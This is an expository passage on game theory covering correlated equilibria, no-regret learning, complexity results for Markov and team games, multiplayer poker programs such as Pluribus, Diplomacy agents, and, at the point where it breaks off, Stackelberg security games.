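A trusted third party, the mediator, draws a combination of actions a with probability x(a) and tells each player only their own part of it. All players know the probabilities but not the draw. The distribution x is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying while the others obey. For every player i and every pair of actions b and c, this means

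Σ x(b, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do, b is the recommended action and c is the alternative. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' actions are independent.

In Chicken, suppose the mediator picks mutual yielding with probability 1/2 and each of the two outcomes with one daring driver with probability 1/4.

- If Row's recommendation is to dare, she knows that Column's is to yield. Daring earns her 7 and yielding 6, so she obeys.
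- If it is to yield, Column's is also to yield with probability 2/3. Yielding earns her 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and daring earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so she gains nothing by disobeying.

Column faces the same choices. Each driver's expected payoff is 6/2 + 7/4 + 2/4 = 5.25, compared with 14/3 (about 4.67) in the mixed Nash equilibrium. The drivers also never crash. No correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total payoff. If the mediator picked mutual yielding more often, a driver who heard "yield" would be sure enough that the other was yielding to dare instead. A traffic light that lets one driver through at random is also a correlated equilibrium, but each driver's expected payoff is then only 4.5.

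The coarse correlated equilibrium, which Moulin and Vial studied in 1978, is weaker still. Players decide whether to obey before they hear the recommendation, and the only alternative is a fixed action c:

Σₐ x(a) · [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(c, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and action c.

Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. With two actions per player the definitions coincide, because always playing one action departs from the recommendation only when the mediator recommends the other. They differ in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three actions uniformly at random and recommends it to both players. They always draw, and a player who switches to any fixed action, such as always playing rock, also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who is told to play rock knows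 that the opponent was told the same and can win by playing paper.

### From payoff tables to compact games

Both sets of inequalities are linear in the probabilities x(a), so a linear program can find either kind of equilibrium. For two players with 1,000 actions each, the program has a million variables and about two million inequalities, or 2,000 for a coarse correlated equilibrium. It can also maximise any linear objective, such as the total payoff. Finding a Nash equilibrium is harder because every x(a) must also be a product of the players' separate probabilities, which is not a linear condition.

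With ten players and ten actions each, the program has 10¹⁰ probabilities but only 10 × 10 × 9 = 900 inequalities. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden exploited this for games with a compact description. Every linear program has a dual, which swaps the roles of unknowns and inequalities. Here the dual has 900 unknown weights, one for each way that a player could swap a recommended action for another. A solution to the dual would prove that no correlated equilibrium exists. Since one always does exist, the dual has no solution, but their algorithm searches for one anyway:

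1. The ellipsoid method, a standard technique for linear programs, proposes a set of weights.
2. For each player, the algorithm treats the weights as rates of switching between actions and finds the mixed strategy that this switching leaves unchanged. If all players use these strategies independently, the weighted gains and losses from swapping cancel out. This gives an inequality that the proposed weights violate.
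3. The ellipsoid method uses the inequality to cut away part of the region where a solution could lie, and proposes new weights. After polynomially many cuts, the region is too small to contain a solution.
4. These cuts alone therefore rule out every solution. By duality, some weighted average of the strategy profiles from step 2 is a correlated equilibrium, and a small linear program finds the weights.

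The mediator draws a profile from a short list, then draws each player's action from that profile. The method works whenever a program can quickly compute expected payoffs under independent play, as in graphical, polymatrix and congestion games.

In 2010 Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found that the original algorithm could miss an exact equilibrium because of a mistake in how it handled numerical precision. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2010), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, repaired the algorithm by replacing each profile from step 2 with a single combination of actions. Their version fixes one player's action at a time, always choosing one that keeps the expected value of the remaining sum at or above zero. The resulting equilibrium is exact, and the mediator only has to draw from a short list of outcomes.

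### Learning the recommendations

Players can also reach these equilibria by repeating the game, without solving a linear program. Suppose they play T rounds, and a mediator then picks one of those rounds uniformly at random and recommends to each player the action they took in it. A player who always plays c instead earns what c would have earned on average against the others' past play. The gain from doing so is the player's average regret for c. If no player's average regret exceeds ε, the mediator's recommendations form an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

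Roughgarden gives the number of rounds for smooth fictitious play, a rule that strongly favours actions with a good record. This number is proportional to (log m)/ε² for m actions per player. With 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1, it is about 690, ignoring constants.

A full correlated equilibrium requires low swap regret. For each action b, take the rounds in which the player chose b and find the replacement c that would have gained the most in those rounds. Swap regret is the sum of these gains over all b, divided by T. If two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors in step, their ordinary regret is zero, but either player would have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock. When every player's swap regret is at most ε, drawing one of the T rounds uniformly at random and telling each player the action they chose in it gives an ε-approximate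 correlated equilibrium, because a player told b learns only that the round is one in which they chose b.

Hart and Mas-Colell's variant of regret matching, which tracks the regret for each possible replacement of the current action, achieves this. In 2007, Blum and Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret, a result that *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) treats as central to this theory. The player runs a separate copy of the rule for each action, and copy b handles the rounds in which the player chooses b. Each copy proposes a mixed strategy, and the player then finds a mixed strategy p such that drawing an action b from p and then drawing an action from copy b's proposal gives the same distribution as p, much as in step 2 of the algorithm above.

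With n actions, this takes about n log n/ε² rounds, or 690,000 for 1,000 actions and ε = 0.1. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*, reduced the dependence on n from slightly more than linear to a power of log n. Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich independently found a very similar algorithm. It runs copies of an ordinary no-regret rule on different time scales, some restarting often and others rarely, and plays the average of their mixed strategies. The number of rounds is

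(log n/ε)^(O(1/ε)).

If the hidden constant in the exponent is 1, this bound is about 190 rounds for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.5, compared with 28,000 for the older method. At ε = 0.1 it is about 2 × 10¹⁸ rounds, and the older method needs far fewer. Peng and Rubinstein proved that any learner needs a number of rounds that either is exponential in 1/ε or grows almost in proportion to n.

The new algorithm is most useful when n is extremely large and a rough answer is enough. In a game tree, the number of plans a player has grows exponentially with the number of information sets, but the logarithm of that number grows only linearly. For any fixed ε, the algorithm therefore finds an approximate correlated equilibrium of a game tree in polynomial time, a problem many researchers had thought intractable.

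### Choosing among correlated equilibria

The linear program for a payoff table can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method for compact games gives no control over which equilibrium it returns, because the strategies in step 2 are chosen only to balance the players' gains from swapping. They found a polynomial-time algorithm for the best equilibrium in anonymous games and in graphical games whose network is close to a tree. In the other classes they studied, including polymatrix and congestion games, finding the best one is NP-hard.

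*Finding any nontrivial coarse correlated equilibrium is hard* shows that, in multiplayer games with a compact representation, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium whose total payoff is strictly higher than that of the worst one. This also holds for approximate equilibria.

Game trees have a similar limit. *Computing Optimal Ex Ante Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best coarse correlated equilibrium in two-player games without chance moves. With chance moves, such as the deal in poker, finding it is NP-hard even for two players.

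### When players learn their recommendations

In a game with several moves, the definition of a correlated equilibrium depends on when players receive their recommendations. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis et al., 2026) gives a small example. Player 1 can stop and earn 5/4, or continue to a second stage in which two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky concerts. If they choose differently, both get 0. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are swapped. The mediator tosses a coin to pick the concert.

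Continuing is worth 3/2 to player 1 on average and stopping is worth 5/4, so she continues if she hears the recommendation only on arrival. If she receives her whole plan at the start, she stops whenever it includes Stravinsky, because continuing would then be worth only 1, so the coin toss is no longer an equilibrium.

In an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, which von Stengel and Forges introduced in 2008, players receive each recommendation only when they reach the information set where they need it. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for this version. In a normal-form correlated equilibrium, players receive their whole plan in advance, which suits a traffic coordinator who sends self-driving cars their routes before departure. Other definitions are possible, and Forges listed five "legitimate" ones in 1993, according to *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*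 (2025).

The normal-form version is much harder to compute accurately. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) proves that a learner in a game tree may need exponentially many rounds to bring swap regret below 1/d^c, where d measures the size of the player's strategy space and c is some constant. The result holds even for a learner with unlimited computing power and relies on no unproved assumption. It is still open whether an algorithm that isn't based on learning could be fast on game trees.

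The same paper proves that computing a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete for a broader class of games, in which players choose points from a polytope (a region with flat sides). The theorem applies when the algorithm must output the equilibrium as a list of polynomially many strategy profiles. The hardness result is unconditional when the error must be exponentially small. For polynomially small errors, it assumes the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, for which OpenAI published a proof in October 2026. The theorem weakens the common view that correlated equilibria are always easier to compute than Nash equilibria.

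One way around the difficulty is to use a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium, in which a player expects the same payoff whichever action the mediator recommends. Seeing the plan early then gives the player no reason to avoid a later stage. The 5.25 equilibrium of Chicken is not of this kind, because a driver told to dare expects 7 and one told to yield expects 14/3. Constant-expectation equilibria always exist, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

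*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* applies this idea to games that move between states. All players see the current state and choose at the same time, and their choices determine the payoffs and influence the next state. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each state, it solves a linear program for every combination of expected payoffs on a grid. With steps of 0.01, there are about 10,000 combinations for two players and about 10²⁰ for ten, so the method is efficient only for a small, fixed number of players. If the mediator draws the recommendations at different states independently, as in this algorithm, the problem is PPAD-hard when there are many players or the error must be exponentially small.

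### Stationary recommendations in Markov games

Games that move between states in this way are called Markov games, and many have no last step. Players then usually discount the future, so a payoff t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, for some γ below 1. The simplest recommendations are stationary, meaning the mediator uses the same probabilities every time play returns to a state.

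*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) proves that finding a stationary correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even for the coarse version with two players, a fixed discount factor and a small constant error. The games in the proof are turn-based, meaning that only one player acts at each state, so there is nothing to correlate and a coarse correlated equilibrium immediately gives a Nash equilibrium.

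This left open whether the problem is still hard when correlation matters. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis et al., 2026) shows that it is. In the paper's games, both players affect the payoffs, but one of them, the controller, alone determines the next state. Each state represents a node of a Pure-Circuit instance. The other player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, while the controller mainly cares about the next state. These incentives force the players to solve the circuit, even though their actions may be strongly correlated.

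Recommendations that depend on the time step avoid the hardness. The mediator solves the last step at each state as an ordinary one-shot game, adds the resulting values to the payoffs of the step before, and works backwards. With discounting, payoffs beyond about ln(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps barely matter. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 this is about 460 steps, so the mediator needs about 460 tables of recommendations instead of one, which a computer can handle easily.

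Foster, Golowich and Kakade (2023), in *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games*, proved that, unless PPAD problems can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time algorithm gives every player low regret when all of them run it independently in a Markov game. The result already holds for two players if their strategies depend only on the current state, and for three if their strategies can use the full history. Each player uses private randomness, so every episode of learning produces a profile of independent strategies. Averaged over all episodes, play is therefore a mixture of relatively few such profiles. Foster and colleagues built Markov games in which any such mixture with low regret yields an approximate Nash equilibrium of a given two-player game.

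If the learners don't know the game, they need a number of episodes exponential in the number of players, even without any assumption about PPAD. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) proves a similar limit for discounted games under PPAD-ETH, but also gives a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm for independent learners. In a game with H steps, the algorithm's error after T episodes is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). For H = 10, reaching an error of 0.1 takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ episodes, ignoring constants.

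### Smooth Nash equilibria

Another relaxation keeps the players independent but limits the alternatives they consider. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) calls a strategy over n actions σ-smooth if it gives no action a probability above 1/(σn). In a σ-smooth Nash equilibrium, no player gains by switching to a σ-smooth strategy. With 1,000 actions and σ = 0.01, a player only considers alternatives that spread their probability over at least ten actions. At σ = 1/n the definition is the same as Nash's, while at σ = 1 the only alternative is to play all actions with equal probability.

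For a fixed number of players, the difficulty depends on σ and on the permitted error ε:

| Smoothness σ | Error ε | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| constant | constant | polynomial time |
| constant | shrinking polynomially with n | PPAD-hard |
| shrinking polynomially with n | constant | about n^(log n) steps, under PPAD-ETH |

The polynomial-time result extends the sampling argument of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta. For an ordinary approximate equilibrium, the sample must be large enough to estimate the payoff of every action, since a player could switch to any single one. Here players can switch only to smooth strategies, which can't concentrate on the few actions whose payoffs the sample estimates badly, so a sample of about log(1/σ)/ε² is enough, however many actions there are. If the equilibrium strategies don't have to be smooth, a randomised algorithm can find an equilibrium in time that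 does not depend on n. Although the deterministic algorithm is polynomial, its running time with σ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1 is about n⁴⁶⁰, ignoring constants, so it is not practical at these values.

In a smooth equilibrium, a player may rarely play an action that is far better than the rest. If one of 1,000 actions earns 1 and the others earn 0, the best smooth strategy at σ = 0.01 earns only 0.1. A player earning 0.1 satisfies the definition but could gain 0.9 by switching to the good action. The concept therefore suits games in which many actions are about equally good, or players who cannot identify the best one precisely.

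### Who sends the signal?

Smooth equilibria don't need the private signal that correlated equilibria rely on, which may not be available. In Chicken, the signal has to be private because if Row could see both recommendations, she would dare whenever both drivers were told to yield. With a public signal, the drivers can only switch between Nash equilibria, whose total payoff is at most 28/3. They then average at most 4.67 each, compared with 5.25 with a private signal.

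The usual reply is that learning agents produce the signal themselves, because they all react to the same past play and their actions become correlated over time without a mediator. This is a good answer for agents that meet repeatedly, have a manageable number of actions, and care about their average payoff. Each agent can check its own regret, and if every agent has low swap regret, the history of play is guaranteed to be close to a correlated equilibrium.

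The guarantee applies only to the whole history of play. In any single round the players randomise independently, and their strategies may be far from any equilibrium. To use the history as a signal in a new game, the players need shared randomness so that they all draw the same past round. V-learning, an algorithm for Markov games, uses shared random bits for this after the learning phase. A player who remembers what everyone did in the drawn round also knows the others' recommendations, so the signal is no longer private. Coarse correlated equilibria are even more fragile, because players must commit to following their recommendations before the draw.

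Learning also doesn't let anyone choose which equilibrium results. In Chicken, one pair of learners may settle on Row always daring, with payoffs of 7 for Row and 2 for Column, while another pair reaches something close to 5.25 each. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) calls this the "selection gap". Papadimitriou and Roughgarden knew of no way to make the standard learning rules find the best equilibrium.

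A larger set of equilibria gives a weaker prediction of what players will do, but Roughgarden points out that researchers can often still bound how bad the outcome will be. The price of anarchy is the ratio between the best possible total payoff and the total in the worst equilibrium. For many routing games and auctions, researchers have bounded this ratio for Nash equilibria with a standard type of proof, and any bound proved this way also holds for every coarse correlated equilibrium. A traffic planner with such a bound therefore has a guarantee on total travel time even without knowing which equilibrium the drivers' learning will produce.

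## Games with three or more players

A third player removes most of what makes two-player zero-sum games easy to solve, even if the payoffs still add up to zero. For example, Chicken becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a bystander who has only one action and whose payoff is the negative of the drivers' combined payoff. The drivers face the same choices as before. Any two-player game can be converted in this way, so finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of any two-player game, as Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*.

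An equilibrium strategy also no longer guarantees its player the equilibrium payoff. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If all three match, nobody pays. It is an equilibrium for each player to show heads or tails with equal probability, and everyone's expected payoff is then 0. But if the other two always show heads, a player who still randomizes this way differs from them half the time and loses 1 a round on average.

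In a two-player zero-sum game, the smallest loss a player can guarantee equals the gain the opponent can guarantee. Some three-player zero-sum games have no such value, because one player cannot guarantee a loss below some positive amount, while the other two, if they randomise independently, cannot guarantee themselves any gain.

Linear programs do not work for games with three or more players, because expected payoffs contain products of the other players' probabilities. The equilibrium probabilities can also be irrational, as in Nash's poker game. An "exact" method for these games is one that gets as close to an equilibrium as the computer's number format allows and cannot get stuck at a point that is not an equilibrium.

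### Following a path from an easy game

Path-following methods, also called homotopy methods, start from a game with an obvious solution and change it gradually into the game of interest. One version uses logit equilibria, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). At λ = 0 all actions are equally likely. As λ grows, players concentrate on their best actions, and in the limit the strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, if the program treats both drivers alike, the probability q of yielding satisfies

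q = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(2 − 3q))).

This gives 0.5 at λ = 0, about 0.57 at λ = 1 and about 0.65 at λ = 10, approaching the equilibrium value of 2/3 as λ increases.

Hou's method for game trees uses a different easy game. Each player maximises (1 − t) times the real payoff plus t times a sum of logarithms of their own sequence weights. The logarithms keep every weight above zero, which makes the path smooth. The program then proceeds as follows:

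1. It starts at t = 1, where the real payoffs don't count and the solution is a strategy profile that the user picks.
2. It takes a small step in the direction in which the path is heading.
3. The step lands slightly off the path, so the program solves the equations nearby to get back onto it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until t is below 10⁻⁴.

Hou tested two versions on random games, 20 of each size. The largest three-player games were eight moves deep with two choices per move, giving 256 endings and 128 information sets. The two versions failed to finish 25% and 15% of these games within the time and iteration limits. Both versions solved all the five-move games, but the eight-move games, which are eight times larger, took about 200 times as long.

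### Dividing up the strategy space

A different approach is to search all strategy profiles systematically. In the exclusion method, which Kimmo Berg and Sandholm published in 2017, the program tests whether it can prove that a region of profiles contains no equilibrium. If it can, it discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region and tests the parts. In Chicken, for example, suppose the region contains all profiles in which both drivers yield with probability at least 0.9. Daring then earns Row at least 0.7 more than yielding, and she yields at least 90% of the time, so her regret is at least 0.63 everywhere in the region and the program can discard it. The number of regions grows quickly with the size of the game, however. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm wrote that even the best complete algorithm could handle only a handful of strategies per player.

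Spatial branch-and-bound also splits regions, but uses optimisation to decide which ones to discard. Černý and colleagues write the search for an equilibrium as

minimise w, subject to
- vᵢ ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)
- σᵢ(a) · (vᵢ − uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ)) ≤ w

for every player i and action a, where each player's probabilities sum to 1. At an equilibrium, vᵢ is the player's best payoff and every action with positive probability earns exactly that, so w = 0. If the program stops early, no player's regret exceeds w times the largest number of actions.

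The products of variables make the problem hard to solve. For two probabilities x and y between 0 and 1, the standard linear bounds on the product xy allow anything from 0 to 0.5 when x = y = 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. If both variables lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the bounds at the same point narrow to 0.24 and 0.26. Replacing each product with its bounds gives a linear program whose optimal value is a lower bound on w in the region. The solver discards the region if this lower bound is worse than the best solution so far, and otherwise splits it, which tightens the bounds.

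Earlier programs used a yes-or-no variable for each action, as in the mixed-integer program for two players, and had to branch on those variables too. The formula above avoids them. It also lets the program start with a fast local method, which usually finds a profile with a small w, so the search can discard most regions early.

Černý and colleagues' program solved each of its 96 test games within an hour. The largest games had six players with six actions each, so their payoff tables contain about 280,000 payoffs. Černý and colleagues say that much larger games are out of reach, mainly because their payoff tables are too large to write out.

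### Quadratic programs for game trees

The same idea works for games with successive moves if the variables are the sequence weights of the sequence form. With three players, the best-response conditions contain products of two opponents' weights. With four players, they contain products of three opponents' weights, but Ganzfried introduces a new variable for the product of each pair, so that no term multiplies more than two variables. The commercial solver Gurobi can then solve the whole problem as a quadratic program by spatial branch-and-bound.

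The test game was three-player Kuhn poker. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of four, and there is one round of betting with a single bet of one chip. The game tree has 601 positions. Ganzfried first removed moves that can be left out without losing all the equilibria, such as folding an ace. This left 415 positions, and Gurobi found an equilibrium in 2.47 seconds, with a regret of about 10⁻¹⁷. On the full game, Gurobi found no equilibrium in 24 hours. Gambit's logit path-following method took 43 seconds on the reduced game but solved the full game in about two and a half minutes.

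Tighter bounds on the variables were enough to solve the full game. The program has a variable for each sequence that measures how much the player would lose by being forced to play it, and the first version let this variable take any nonnegative value. But no player can lose more than the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, which is 6 chips here. Ganzfried (2026), in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, added this bound and similar ones. All eight versions with bounds solved the full game in under 17 seconds, while the version without them found no solution in 300 seconds.

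The improved program still could not solve the game with one extra card (five in total) in eight hours, and Ganzfried knows of no exact algorithm that can.

### Running self-play anyway

For larger games, people run CFR or fictitious play, even though neither is guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium with more than two players. CFR still drives each player's average regret to zero, so the history of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the program returns each player's average strategy separately, which loses the correlation. Suppose two players in Chicken alternate between the two outcomes in which one dares and the other yields. Neither has any regret, because each earns 4.5 on average, more than it would have earned by always daring or always yielding. But each player's average strategy is to dare half the time, and these strategies are not an equilibrium, because either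 player would earn more by always yielding. The same happens in a three-player zero-sum game if a third player pays the other two their Chicken payoffs.

Measured regrets are still often small. In 2010, Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron used CFR on three-player Kuhn poker with four cards and found a profile in which no player could gain more than 0.0045 by deviating. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, ran CFR, fictitious play and a gradient method for 20,000 iterations on the five- and six-card versions.

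The gradient method changes the strategies in the direction that lowers the sum of all players' regrets fastest. If a step leads to an invalid strategy, the method moves to the nearest valid one. Minimising the sum works much better than minimising the largest regret directly. On the five-card game, the largest regret was 0.0016 with the sum and 0.0236 with the direct approach, probably because the player with the largest regret keeps changing.

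With five cards, CFR did extremely well for several hundred iterations and then got much worse. Fictitious play improved quickly but oscillated, and the gradient method improved slowly and steadily. With six cards, CFR and fictitious play beat the gradient method throughout. The best results came from running fictitious play for 1,000 iterations, picking the profile with the smallest regret, and improving it with the gradient method. This brought the regret well below 10⁻⁴ on the game that no exact method had solved. No theorem predicted these results, and the tests covered only two sizes of one small poker game.

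Gradient methods can also handle payoff tables that are too large to write out, because they can estimate the direction of improvement from a sample of the payoffs. ADIDAS, which Ian Gemp and others published in 2022, works on games with billions of outcomes. Its estimates are biased, so it can settle on a profile that is not an equilibrium, but it always returned an approximate equilibrium on Černý and colleagues' 96 games. When they stopped their own program as soon as it matched ADIDAS's accuracy, it was faster than ADIDAS on small games and took about as long on the largest.

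The standard implementation of ADIDAS reports the average of the players' regrets instead of the largest. In a six-player game, the largest can be up to six times the average.

### Pluribus and six-player poker

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, was the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, the most common form of poker. Its training used a version of CFR that samples hands and took eight days on one 64-core server. This came to 12,400 core-hours, which would have cost about $144 to rent. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where both researchers worked, Libratus had needed around 15 million core-hours for the two-player game.

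To make the game manageable, Brown and Sandholm grouped similar hands together and allowed Pluribus between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Training produced a rough strategy for the whole game, which they called the blueprint. Pluribus follows it in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searches for a better strategy for the current situation. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

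A search that stops before the end of the game has to estimate what happens afterwards, and in games with hidden information a single number is not enough. If a player of rock-paper-scissors assumes that the opponent will always play each move a third of the time, all three moves seem to be worth 0, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy, even though an opponent who notices can beat it with paper. The search in Pluribus therefore lets each player choose among four ways to continue after the search horizon: the blueprint, and versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. A one-sided strategy would do badly against at least one of these. Pluribus also computes its strategy for every hand it might hold before playing its actual hand, so that its bets don't reveal its cards.

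Brown and Sandholm tested the program in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. They used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results.

| | One Pluribus, five professionals | Five copies of Pluribus, one professional |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 13, five at a time | Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, separately |
| Hands | 10,000 over 12 days | 5,000 each |
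| Pluribus's winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | 48 | 32 |
| Standard error | 25 | 15 |
| p-value (one-sided) | 0.028 | 0.014 |

Winning 48 per hand is a very high rate among professionals, but given the standard error, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 100. In the second format, the copies of Pluribus could not collude against the professional, because Pluribus does not know who its opponents are and never adapts to them.

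Brown and Sandholm did not claim that Pluribus plays an equilibrium strategy. Their algorithms are not guaranteed to find one with six players, and they doubted that an equilibrium would be the right goal. As in Chicken, if each player computes an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form one. In their example, several players each pick a point on a ring, trying to be as far from each other as possible. Every evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but players who choose their points from different arrangements are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong humans consistently.

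### Diplomacy and human partners

That goal is harder to reach by self-play when winning requires cooperation. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight for control of Europe and write their orders at the same time. An army usually needs support from other armies to advance, often including another player's, so a player whose moves nobody understands gets no help. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

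*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes a program that learned the seven-player game without human data, and gives evidence that its strategy is incompatible with those of programs trained on human games. In one experiment, the researchers started from a network trained on human games and improved it by self-play. Stopping the self-play early and using a fixed network trained on human games to propose moves each made the program better against human-like opponents. Longer self-play tended to move the program towards conventions that only its own copies shared.

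Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, addressed this by penalising strategies that differ from human play. If τ is a network's prediction of what a person would do, the program chooses the strategy π that maximises

expected value − λ · KL(π, τ),

where KL again measures how far apart two distributions are. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to τ(a) · exp(value(a)/λ). Suppose people choose order A 80% of the time and order B 20%, and the program values A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. With λ = 0.1 it chooses B about 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. A large λ therefore imitates people, and a small one mostly pursues value. DeepNash used a similar penalty to make self-play settle down, but here the reference strategy is a human one, so it also influences which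 conventions the program learns.

Bakhtin and colleagues proved that their planning method has no regret if the penalty counts as part of the payoff. They entered two programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Both programs had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo rating.

Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, used this kind of planning in the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate in writing. A language model wrote messages that fitted the planned moves. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

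### Two teams

In a team zero-sum game, all members of a team get the same payoff and the other team gets its negative. If teammates can communicate freely, each team acts as a single player, and the game is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game. Brown and Sandholm make this point about Dota 2, a video game with five players a side. In bridge, partners cannot agree on their plays in secret, and this kind of restriction can greatly reduce what a team can guarantee. Suppose two of the players in the heads-or-tails game above form a team. If they can secretly toss one coin and both show the result, they win 1 a round on average whatever the third player does. Without the shared coin, they can't guarantee any gain.

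Two papers from June 2026 show that such games are as hard as general ones. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, and Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, reached the result independently. The difficulty depends on the size of the teams:

| Teams | Finding an equilibrium | Permitted regret |
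|---|---|---|
| 1 against 1 | polynomial time | none |
| 2 or more against 1 | CLS-complete | exponentially small |
| 2 or more against 2 or more | PPAD-complete | polynomially small |

When a team faces a single opponent, known algorithms reach a regret of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε, and the problem is hard only when ε is exponentially small. With two players on each side, no algorithm can reach a regret of ε in time polynomial in 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.

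Both papers treat the game as a min-max problem. One side chooses x to minimize a function f(x, y), and the other chooses y to maximize it. The task is to find a stationary point, where neither side can noticeably improve f for itself by a small change. In a team game, f is one team's payoff and is linear in each player's strategy. A player who can't gain by a small change therefore can't gain by a large one either, so the stationary points are the equilibria.

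The hardness proofs first build a function with products of three variables. It encodes two problems, a Pure-Circuit instance and a linear variational inequality, and finding a solution to either one is PPAD-hard. The second problem is to find, given a matrix D and a vector c, a point z in a cube such that (Dz + c) · (z′ − z) is not noticeably negative for any other point z′ in the cube. At every stationary point, either the signals pass correctly through the circuit, which solves the first problem, or some signal fails, and the way it fails gives a solution to the second.

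The next step removes the products of three variables, since otherwise one team would need at least three players. This cannot preserve solutions exactly, because a quadratic min-max problem always has a rational solution, while some cubic ones have only irrational solutions. But an approximation is enough. Any product xyz is a combination of cubes such as x³ and (x + y)³, and tangents closely approximate the curve x³ from below. Anagnostides and colleagues add a variable that selects the highest tangent. The tangent at p, 3p²x − 2p³, is linear in x, so its product with the new variable is only quadratic.

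Finally, each of four players represents many variables at once, like the lawyers in the original PPAD proof. Anagnostides and colleagues think the result explains why natural learning algorithms can fail to converge even with two players on each side. They leave open whether a fixed regret such as 0.01 is also hard to reach when the number of players is fixed.

### Win rates and regret

Pluribus's regret is what one player could gain by switching strategy at a table where the other five all play like Pluribus. Only the match with five copies of Pluribus tested this, because in the match against five professionals only one seat followed its strategy. Elias and Ferguson both lost to the copies, but they were only two people with 5,000 hands each to find a weakness, and a dedicated program could do far better. In the two-player game, Lisý and Bowling's simple search-based opponent won more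 than 3 big blinds a hand from strong programs, over 60 times what Pluribus won in either format. Pluribus may not be that exploitable, but its win rates don't rule it out.

A Diplomacy program trained only by self-play may be near an equilibrium and still do badly among people, who follow other conventions. Being near an equilibrium here means that a player facing only copies of the program could gain little by deviating.

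Strong play is therefore weak evidence of low regret when there are three or more players. Computing the regret directly is better when the game is small enough. Ganzfried did this for five-card Kuhn poker and found that CFR got worse after its good start. Low regret also guarantees a player less than it does in two-player zero-sum games. The even mixture in the heads-or-tails game has no regret, but a player who uses it loses 1 a round if the other two always show heads.

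## Equilibrium computation in security, advertising, electricity and robotics

Police forces, advertising platforms, energy economists and robotics researchers also compute equilibria. Their games are usually general-sum and often have more than two players, so finding a Nash equilibrium is hard in general. In each field, people solve an easier problem instead.

### Patrols that an attacker can watch

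An airport has more places to guard than patrols, so police have to randomise where they patrol. In the standard model, a defender chooses the patrols and an attacker chooses a target. Attackers can watch the airport before they act, so researchers use the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the defender commits to a mixed strategy first and the attacker best-responds to it.

Suppose there is one patrol and two terminals. The police's payoff comes first in each cell.

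| Attack on | Patrol there | Patrol elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Main terminal** | 0, −2 | −8, 6 |
| **Small terminal** | 0, −2 | −3, 2 |

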